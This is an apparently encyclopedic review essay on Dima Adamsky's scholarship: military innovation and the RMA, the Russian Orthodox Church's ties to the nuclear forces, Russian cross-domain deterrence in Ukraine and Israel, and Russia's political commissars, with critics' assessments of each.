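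The institutional part of this argument is the strongest, and it depends little on psychology. By Adamsky's account, thousands of people in Soviet academies and the General Staff did the kind of work that a dozen people under Marshall did in Washington. The psychological part rests on research about whole populations, and applying it to intelligence analysts and staff officers requires a further inference. The point about induction also fits Israel poorly, because officers there saw a spectacular example in 1982 and drew no theory from it. Adamsky blames that delay on the IDF's intellectual conservatism and its lack of any body suited to the task.

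Soviet officers had another reason to expect revolutions in war. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), a study of Russian and Chinese debates about military AI, takes the list of three revolutions from Adamsky and links Soviet interest in such revolutions to Marxism, which taught that changes in technology and production change the character of war. An officer taught this would look for a military revolution whether or not he came from a high-context society.

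Reviewers disagree about where Israel belongs in the scheme. In *Dima Adamsky, The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), the sociologist Thomas Crosbie lists Israel with Russia as a high-context society, while Farley groups it with the United States as a practical one. Farley is closer to the book, in which Adamsky calls Israeli communication "ultra-low-context". Israelis prize blunt speech, which they call *dugri*, and subordinates show little deference to superiors.

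Adamsky describes Israel, unlike the United States, as only moderately individualist, with strong loyalty to the group. This mixture weakens Crosbie's complaint that the scheme is a rigid choice between two types. It also makes the theory harder to apply, because if a culture can have some of the traits without the others, it is no longer obvious which one produced the result.

### What the critics say

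Crosbie asks how Marshall's staff managed to think like Soviet theorists if American culture prevents it: "Are they not products of American culture?" Adamsky had anticipated the question. He writes that the staff consciously suppressed most of the habits of American strategic culture, and calls them the exception that proved the rule. This defence is weak, because no evidence could disprove the theory if every counterexample were dismissed as an exception.

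The idea's fate after it left Marshall's office is better evidence for Adamsky's argument. Marshall and his colleague Andrew Krepinevich had put methods and organisation first, but the armed forces turned the RMA into a programme of new technology. If national habits are as strong as Adamsky says, one would expect this when a small group of unusual thinkers passes an idea on to everyone else. But defence contractors and service budgets could have had the same effect.

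Crosbie also objects that Adamsky never judges whether the RMA was a sound idea, so readers cannot tell whether Soviet theorists were better at predicting war or merely more imaginative. Adamsky says that he is writing intellectual history, "regardless of its combat utility". But he also writes of officers who "grasped" the revolution and others who failed to, which implies that there was something real to grasp. The American general H. R. McMaster took nearly the opposite lesson from the book. In a review for *Survival* that the publisher quotes, he valued it for helping to explain why so many strategists accepted false assumptions about future war.

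In *Contemporary Military Innovation*, a volume he edited with Bjerga, Adamsky came closer to addressing whether the idea was sound. According to Sapolsky (2012), who reviewed it under the same title, the contributors compare the RMA, an innovation that armies anticipated, with the adaptations soldiers made in Iraq and Afghanistan. Itai Brun and Carmit Valensi describe an "Other RMA", in which Islamist fighters hide from sensors and try to win by not losing. Sapolsky himself concluded that the RMA had not yet been proven against a capable opponent.

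The same problem arises with the 2006 Lebanon war. Adamsky argues that the war did not test the new Israeli concept, because officers had received it only months earlier and barely understood it. Farley finds this confusing, since Adamsky credits the IDF with adopting the RMA and then excuses its performance because it had not finished adopting it. Farley suggests instead that the concept was suited to a different kind of enemy. Precision strikes on key points can paralyse a modern army that depends on them, but Hezbollah may not have had such points. Both explanations could be right. Adamsky is convincing on how poorly officers understood the concept, but he does not show that a well-trained IDF would have succeeded with it.

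Farley also doubts that the theory could have predicted who would adopt the RMA and when. Adamsky's claim about aptitude implies that Russian officers will tend to theorise early about a new technology and American officers late. But he developed the theory from three cases whose outcomes he already knew, and those cases were not independent, because the Americans learned from the Soviets and the Israelis learned from both. A fair test would need a country or technology he had not studied.

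### The book in current debates

Military writers still use the book to identify problems in their own armed forces. A 2025 article in Small Wars Journal draws on Adamsky's description of American individualism to explain why senior leaders favour small innovations from junior officers. It combines this with another scholar's theory about which states are able to adopt new technology, and concludes that the Pentagon often innovates haphazardly.

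Ori Biran applied the book to Israel in *What Israel can learn from Russia about thinking ahead in war*, published in The Jerusalem Post on 15 November 2026. He cites Adamsky's point that Soviet officers understood the new kind of war before they had the means to fight it, while Israelis built the parts first. Biran thinks this is still Israel's weakness. He writes that the IDF has adapted well in battle since the Hamas attack of October 2023, but that the country's security concept remains largely unwritten. Russia's first theory of the Ukraine war collapsed in 2022, and its officers began writing another. Biran wants Israel to create a standing forum for such work, independent of the chain of command.

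Adamsky's history gives some reasons to be cautious about this proposal. The Soviet General Staff had the best theory of its day but could not build an army able to apply it. Israel also had a body of full-time theorists from the mid-1990s, though inside the military, and the theorists' ideas reached the General Staff and most senior officers. Many of those officers repeated the new vocabulary without understanding it, and some were too embarrassed to admit this.

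## Church, nuclear weapons and deterrence in Russia

In *Russian Nuclear Orthodoxy* (2019), Adamsky explains how the Russian Orthodox Church came to work so closely with the country's nuclear forces, and asks how this could affect decisions about the weapons. Priests were going to sea with nuclear submarine crews a generation after the Soviet officers in *The Culture of Military Innovation* had learned Marxism at their academies. *The Russian Way of Deterrence* (2023) came out during the war in Ukraine, so reviewers could immediately compare its account of Russian coercion with events.

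### The Church and the weapons designers

Before 1991, few Soviet institutions were further apart than the Church and the nuclear forces. The state had suppressed nearly all public worship, and most people in the nuclear forces were convinced atheists. In 1946 the authorities turned Sarov, a monastery town associated with the hermit Saint Seraphim, into a closed city where scientists built the first Soviet atomic bomb.

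The Soviet collapse gave the Russian Orthodox Church and the country's nuclear weapons scientists a reason to talk. The scientists lost their funding and prestige, and a government that hoped to join the West saw little need for them, while the Church had become the most trusted institution in the country. Irina du Quenoy, a specialist on religion in Russian politics, retells Adamsky's account of a visit by Patriarch Aleksii II to Sarov in August 1991. The patriarch's hosts were nervous at first, but concluded that bishops and weapons scientists were "people of the same circle who perceive state interests in the same way".

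Adamsky divides what followed into three decades. In the 1990s the Church used its good reputation to support the weapons industry. The patriarch hosted a conference on nuclear weapons and national security at his Moscow residence in 1996, and senior figures in the industry later said it had helped them survive. Officers and soldiers were also turning to priests on their own initiative, because their work was lonely and dangerous and communism no longer gave it a purpose.

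Vladimir Putin made the partnership state policy in the 2000s. Bases acquired chapels, and Long-Range Aviation, which operates the nuclear bombers, began holding cross processions in the air. In a cross procession on the ground, Orthodox believers walk behind a cross and icons. In the 2010s the Church became part of daily work and training. In 2012, for example, the Moscow Engineering Physics Institute, one of the country's leading nuclear schools, opened a department of theology.

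Clergy and nuclear officials also came to share a story that Seraphim of Sarov had foretold Russia's "nuclear shield", so it was no accident that the bomb was developed there. Alexey Obukhov, a Russian diplomat, objected that the Soviet government had chosen the monastery as part of its campaign against religion. The story spread anyway, along with the belief that Russia could not keep either its Orthodox faith or a strong nuclear arsenal without the other.

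### Whether faith affects nuclear decisions

Adamsky suggests that Russian leaders may expect their threats to be taken more seriously if they look like believers prepared to act against the odds. He also asks whether religious belief could prolong a war or change how it escalates. But he found no systematic Church teaching on how to use nuclear weapons, so nobody can infer Russian targeting plans from Orthodox theology. He describes the Church's institutional effects more definitely. It may take sides in bureaucratic rivalries, help with mobilisation and improve an Orthodox officer's chances of promotion.

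In 2019 the *Texas National Security Review* published a roundtable on the book. All five contributors accepted that the Church had become well established in the nuclear forces, and Jon Askonas called the evidence overwhelming. Some Russian security experts had not known about the Church's position in these forces until Adamsky described it to them.

The contributors disagreed about the consequences. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear policy, was the most worried. He reasoned that leaders who believe in an end time might fear escalation less, and that leaders who feel a duty to all Russian speakers might extend nuclear protection beyond Russia's borders. He added that nothing in the book suggests an eagerness for nuclear war.

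Olga Oliker of the International Crisis Group thought Adamsky had inferred the Church's influence partly from its presence. To separate the two, she wanted comparisons with the rest of the Russian military, with other faiths and with other countries. She did take seriously one piece of evidence, Putin's remark in autumn 2018 that after a nuclear war Russians would go to heaven as martyrs, while the aggressors would simply be wiped out. She found the remark more worrying after reading the book, but still doubted that Putin or his officers were eager to test whether they would become martyrs.

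Anya Fink, an analyst of Russian strategy, thought Adamsky had paid too little attention to opposition. More than 90 prominent academics protested against the theology department, and its staff turned out to be mostly historians. She also could not tell from the book whether young scientists and soldiers were believers or attended services only because refusing might hurt them.

In 2019 the Sarov weapons centre advertised for a supplier of icons of Saint Seraphim and the canonised admiral Fedor Ushakov, Kofman (2019) reported in *Blessed Be Thy Nuclear Weapons*. According to Fink, the order included 76 icons covered in rhinestones and 165 books about Seraphim. The state nuclear company explained that these made better souvenirs than vodka. The order shows that the centre is comfortable with the Church, but it is very weak evidence of how its staff would behave in a nuclear crisis.

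Du Quenoy finds Adamsky convincing on the Church's part in the recovery of the nuclear forces, but wishes he had said more about other causes, such as Moscow's growing estrangement from the West. Another cause appears in Adamsky's own work on deterrence. Russia's conventional forces were so weak in the 1990s that the government turned to nuclear weapons to deter even a conventional attack, so it would probably have paid for the missiles without the patriarch's help.

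Adamsky published no reply in the roundtable, but he returned to Oliker's doubt four years later in *The Russian Way of Deterrence*, where he cites her review and writes that the Kremlin "is unlikely to test its martyrdom". He now suggests that Russian leaders exploit a reputation for faith to make their threats more believable, much as President Richard Nixon hoped to frighten opponents by seeming a little mad. This claim is more modest than the one Oliker questioned, and easier to defend, because it does not depend on knowing what Putin privately believes. The political scientist Cynthia Roberts is unconvinced even by this version, noting that Putin's nuclear language has almost never sounded as terrifying as Mao Zedong's.

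### Deterrence à la Russe

When the Russian government gave nuclear weapons their new task in the 1990s, its officers had no theory for it. Soviet strategists had planned to win a nuclear war outright and had dismissed limited nuclear war as nonsense. Their successors adapted American Cold War writing. At first they concentrated on nuclear threats, including the idea that a single limited strike might persuade an attacker to stop.

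From the mid-2000s Russia began to acquire long-range precision missiles, and the theorists added a conventional stage, in which selective strikes on military or civilian infrastructure would serve as a last warning before any use of nuclear weapons. Russia's official military doctrine of 2014 included this "non-nuclear deterrence". Since then Russian writers have combined all these measures under the name "strategic deterrence". Adamsky gave the combination an English name in the title of his November 2015 paper, *Cross-Domain Coercion*.

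Informational pressure connects the other two kinds by conveying nuclear and conventional warnings to the opponent. Daniel Rakov, an Israeli specialist on Russia who reviewed the book for INSS in December 2024, explains that Russians count everything that does not shoot as informational: cyberattacks, electronic warfare, psychological operations, subversion and even diplomacy. These tools also let Moscow keep up the pressure in peacetime at low risk, because they fall short of the usual legal definitions of war. In a crisis, Russia might hack a neighbour's power grid, then hit a few military targets with missiles while holding a nuclear exercise to discourage anyone from helping.

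Western strategists usually separate deterrence from compellence, announce a red line, and try to show that they have the ability and the will to punish anyone who crosses it. If war breaks out, they consider deterrence to have failed. Adamsky finds that Russian theorists rarely separate deterrence from compellence and rely more on action than on announcements. They believe some active engagement with the opponent is needed before a threat can work. They also use the same term before, during and after a war, so the outbreak of fighting can count as a move to a more forceful stage of deterrence.

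Adamsky attributes these habits to Russian strategic culture. A preference for holistic thinking, which he described in his 2010 book, leads theorists to treat nuclear, conventional and informational measures as one system. The military tradition of "cunningness" favours attacking an opponent's weak points instead of matching his strengths. Russian officers see struggle between states as permanent, with peace and war differing only in intensity. Language also plays a part, since *sderzhivanie*, the Russian word for deterrence, means holding back something already in motion, such as a horse or tears, whereas the English word comes from a root meaning terror.

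Specialists found most of this description persuasive, with some corrections. Kofman dislikes Adamsky's habit of inventing terms because an outsider's label can create confusion about what Russians think. He points out that Russian theorists match their methods to types and phases of conflict and rarely write about "domains", so he prefers "integrated coercion". Dara Massicot, an analyst of the Russian military at the Carnegie Endowment, disagrees with Adamsky about *prinuzhdenie*, the Russian word for compellence. Adamsky considers it close to intimidation, but she compares it with the Western concept because Russian pilots and naval crews make dangerously close approaches specifically to force foreign aircraft and ships to leave. If she is right, Russians distinguish compellence from deterrence more clearly in practice than in their terminology.

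The cultural explanation is more controversial. Cynthia Roberts discusses the political scientist Jack Snyder, who introduced the idea of strategic culture in 1977 to explain why the Soviet Union rejected limited nuclear strikes. Later evidence pointed to the simpler explanation that the Soviet military could not have carried out such strikes in a controlled way until the 1980s. Snyder later called culture "an explanation of last resort". Roberts doubts that understanding Russian coercion requires studying Russian culture, and asks why, if culture matters so much, the results do not differ more from those of other countries.

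Adamsky observes that Russians have no real equivalent of deterrence by denial, which means convincing an attacker that he cannot succeed. Massicot, who admires the book, offers another material explanation here, noting that denial is expensive and that Russia has a vast territory to defend and comparatively little money. Kofman defends culture as context that helps to explain the minority of cases in which a state appears to act against its own interests. That is reasonable, but Adamsky goes further in his introduction, stating that cultural factors account for the peculiarities of the Russian approach. To show this, he would need cases in which countries with similar resources and a different culture behaved differently.

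Michael Petersen of the Center for Naval Analyses wanted Adamsky to give culture more weight. He suggested that a century of revolution, invasion and famine left Russians with an inherited trauma, and that constant watchfulness towards enemies is one of its symptoms. This conjecture is interesting but even harder to test than Adamsky's.

### The culmination point and the war in Ukraine

The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz wrote that an attacking army reaches a point where advancing further weakens it and exposes it to defeat. Adamsky applies the idea to threats. More pressure makes an opponent more likely to give way until it reaches a "culmination point", after which further pressure leads the opponent to arm, find allies or fight. Adamsky thinks Russia has repeatedly misjudged this point since it annexed Crimea in 2014, sometimes pressing too weakly and sometimes too hard.

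Adamsky finished the book a few months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and he added only preliminary thoughts on the war. According to Rakov, Adamsky suggests that Putin did not want a war in December 2021, or at least not the one he got. Putin sent the Western powers an ultimatum to make them renegotiate Europe's security arrangements. But Russia had made so many threats over the previous decade that Western governments took the ultimatum as a pretext for an invasion Russia had already decided on. Adamsky blames the Kremlin's poor methods of checking how opponents understood its signals, a weakness he also finds in Israel and the West.

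The Naval Review's assessment of the book gives a different explanation, that Russia's prewar coercion failed because the threats were not credible. A threat works only if the target believes that the threatened action will follow if it refuses and will not follow if it agrees. On Adamsky's reading, Western governments believed the first part but doubted the second, so making the threat more frightening would not have helped.

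Rakov's evidence for overshooting is mixed. Russian cyberattacks and election interference did bring painful sanctions. He also mentions that Finland and Sweden joined NATO, which doubled the length of Russia's border with the alliance. But they joined after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so their accession is better evidence that the war backfired than that the threats did.

Petersen uses the book to explain why Russia invaded Ukraine when many Western experts had thought it would not, because an invasion would so obviously harm Russia. Adamsky writes that by Russian standards an invasion is "merely a transition to the forceful stage of coercive pressure". This helps explain why Moscow planned a quick operation supported by subversion. Kofman agrees that culture helps explain this, but adds that the American planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq made similar assumptions. By its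 own definition of deterrence, Moscow may not regard the outbreak of war as a failure, but it still failed to make Ukraine submit.

During the war Russia used nuclear threats mainly to limit Western help. Kofman sees evidence that the threats worked, since Western governments sent weapons slowly and restricted their use. But those governments also kept crossing lines that Moscow seemed to have drawn, and each time Russia did little in response, its next threat became less believable. He concludes that the coercion was at best a partial success, and notes that governments may have cited the danger of escalation to justify caution they preferred for other reasons. Cynthia Roberts considers the threats more effective, because even a delay in deliveries gave the Russian army opportunities, whether or not it used them.

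She also distinguishes these threats from a 2022 episode in which Russian commanders reportedly considered using one or two tactical nuclear weapons to stop their front from collapsing. The front held, and they reportedly decided that nuclear weapons would not help. Fear of retaliation, fear of uncontrolled escalation or the political cost of breaking the nuclear taboo could also explain Russia's restraint. Roberts treats these explanations as hypotheses to test, and thinks that appealing to culture cannot replace testing them.

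Adamsky became more worried in his wartime writing. In *Russia's New Nuclear Normal* (2023), he wrote that the war had made Russian strategists rely more on nuclear weapons and the public more used to them, and that the military was working on a new concept for operations by its "strategic deterrence forces". In a January 2024 talk, he warned that Russian media and public figures were discussing even a nuclear first strike as acceptable.

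In his 2024 review of the book for the Journal of Peace Research, Pavel Baev, a scholar based in Norway, doubts that the sophisticated theory still describes what Russia does. He writes that Russian methods have become cruder since the invasion. Where Adamsky describes coordinated moves, Baev sees a "cacophony of disinformation", clumsy sabotage and bluffs. Adamsky partly anticipated this by devoting a chapter to the gap between Russian theory and practice. Kofman thinks readers should keep that gap in mind whenever they read about Russian concepts, and Massicot found a similar one in her research on Russian grand strategy. But if the gap is wide enough, studying the theory will not help Western governments much in predicting Russia's next move.

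In *Quo Vadis, Russian Deterrence?*, an article on the effects of the war, Adamsky (2025) finds that one of Moscow's main priorities is a strategy for coercing a non-nuclear opponent of nearly equal strength. The description fits Ukraine, whose army fought on despite Russia's nuclear arsenal. Most earlier Russian theory concerned the United States and NATO. The finding suggests that Russian theorists recognise a failure and are trying to learn from it. It does not answer Baev's complaint, which is about how Russia behaves.

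Adamsky expects Russian experts to develop an applied theory that reduces the risk of crossing the culmination point. Cynthia Roberts calls this a gamble where nuclear weapons are concerned, because neither he nor they can say in advance where the point lies. Even in hindsight it can be hard to locate, because both too little pressure and too much can end in war. Determining which mistake a government made requires evidence of how its opponent understood the threats.

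### Israel and the attack of 7 October 2023

Adamsky compares Russia's approach with the Israeli ideas that deterrence accumulates over many rounds of fighting and that Israel should wage a "war between the wars", a campaign of limited strikes in nominal peacetime. He observes that Israeli planners have also tried to locate the culmination point, and that neither country is good at criticising its own failures. He finished revising the book before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

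Rakov uses these ideas to explain why Israel failed to deter the attack. Israeli leaders believed their limited strikes on Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran demonstrated strength, but in Rakov's view their enemies concluded that Israel was afraid of a large war. The frequent clashes also weakened Israel's red lines and let its opponents study its weak points, so Israel passed the culmination point without noticing.

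This fits what Israelis have since written about their leaders' complacency, but Rakov cites no evidence of how Hamas interpreted the strikes. If Hamas took them as a sign of fear, one could equally say that Israel had applied too little force. Rakov also draws on the political scientist Amir Lupovici for an explanation that does not depend on a culmination point, which is that deterrence had become so much a part of Israeli strategic culture that officials found it hard to question the claim that Hamas was deterred.

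Rakov considers strategic culture a useful framework, but reports that two other reviewers, Carl Van Dyke and James Wirtz, do not. They consider it too vague for evidence to refute, and hold that deterrence works by the same principles everywhere, whatever each country's officers think about it.

### *The New Commissars*

In *The New Commissars*, Adamsky returns to the people who shape Russian soldiers' beliefs. He studies the organisation of political officers, priests and psychologists in the Ministry of Defence, which other Russian security agencies have begun to copy. Its staff are responsible for the loyalty, motivation and mental stability of soldiers and civilians. The Harriman Institute's summary of his February 2025 lecture describes both the military's intervention in politics and the spread of politics within the military as unprecedented in scale.

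The book grows out of his work on the Church. In its review of *Russian Nuclear Orthodoxy*, Russia Matters, a Harvard project, noted that chaplains had already taken over some of the Soviet political officers' duties, such as keeping up morale and making sure that soldiers were reliable in combat. Political officers are now back in large numbers. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army’s Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars* quotes Viktor Goremykin, the deputy defence minister in charge of them, as saying that their organisations had more than tripled in size. He gave no absolute numbers, but said that most of the new posts were in individual units, especially those fighting in Ukraine.

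The book containing Adamsky's full account has been delayed. A July 2023 biography of Adamsky listed it for publication by Cambridge University Press in 2024, with the subtitle *Militarization of Politics and Politization of Military in Russia*. The Harriman Institute still described the book as forthcoming in February 2025, as did ICDS in May 2026.
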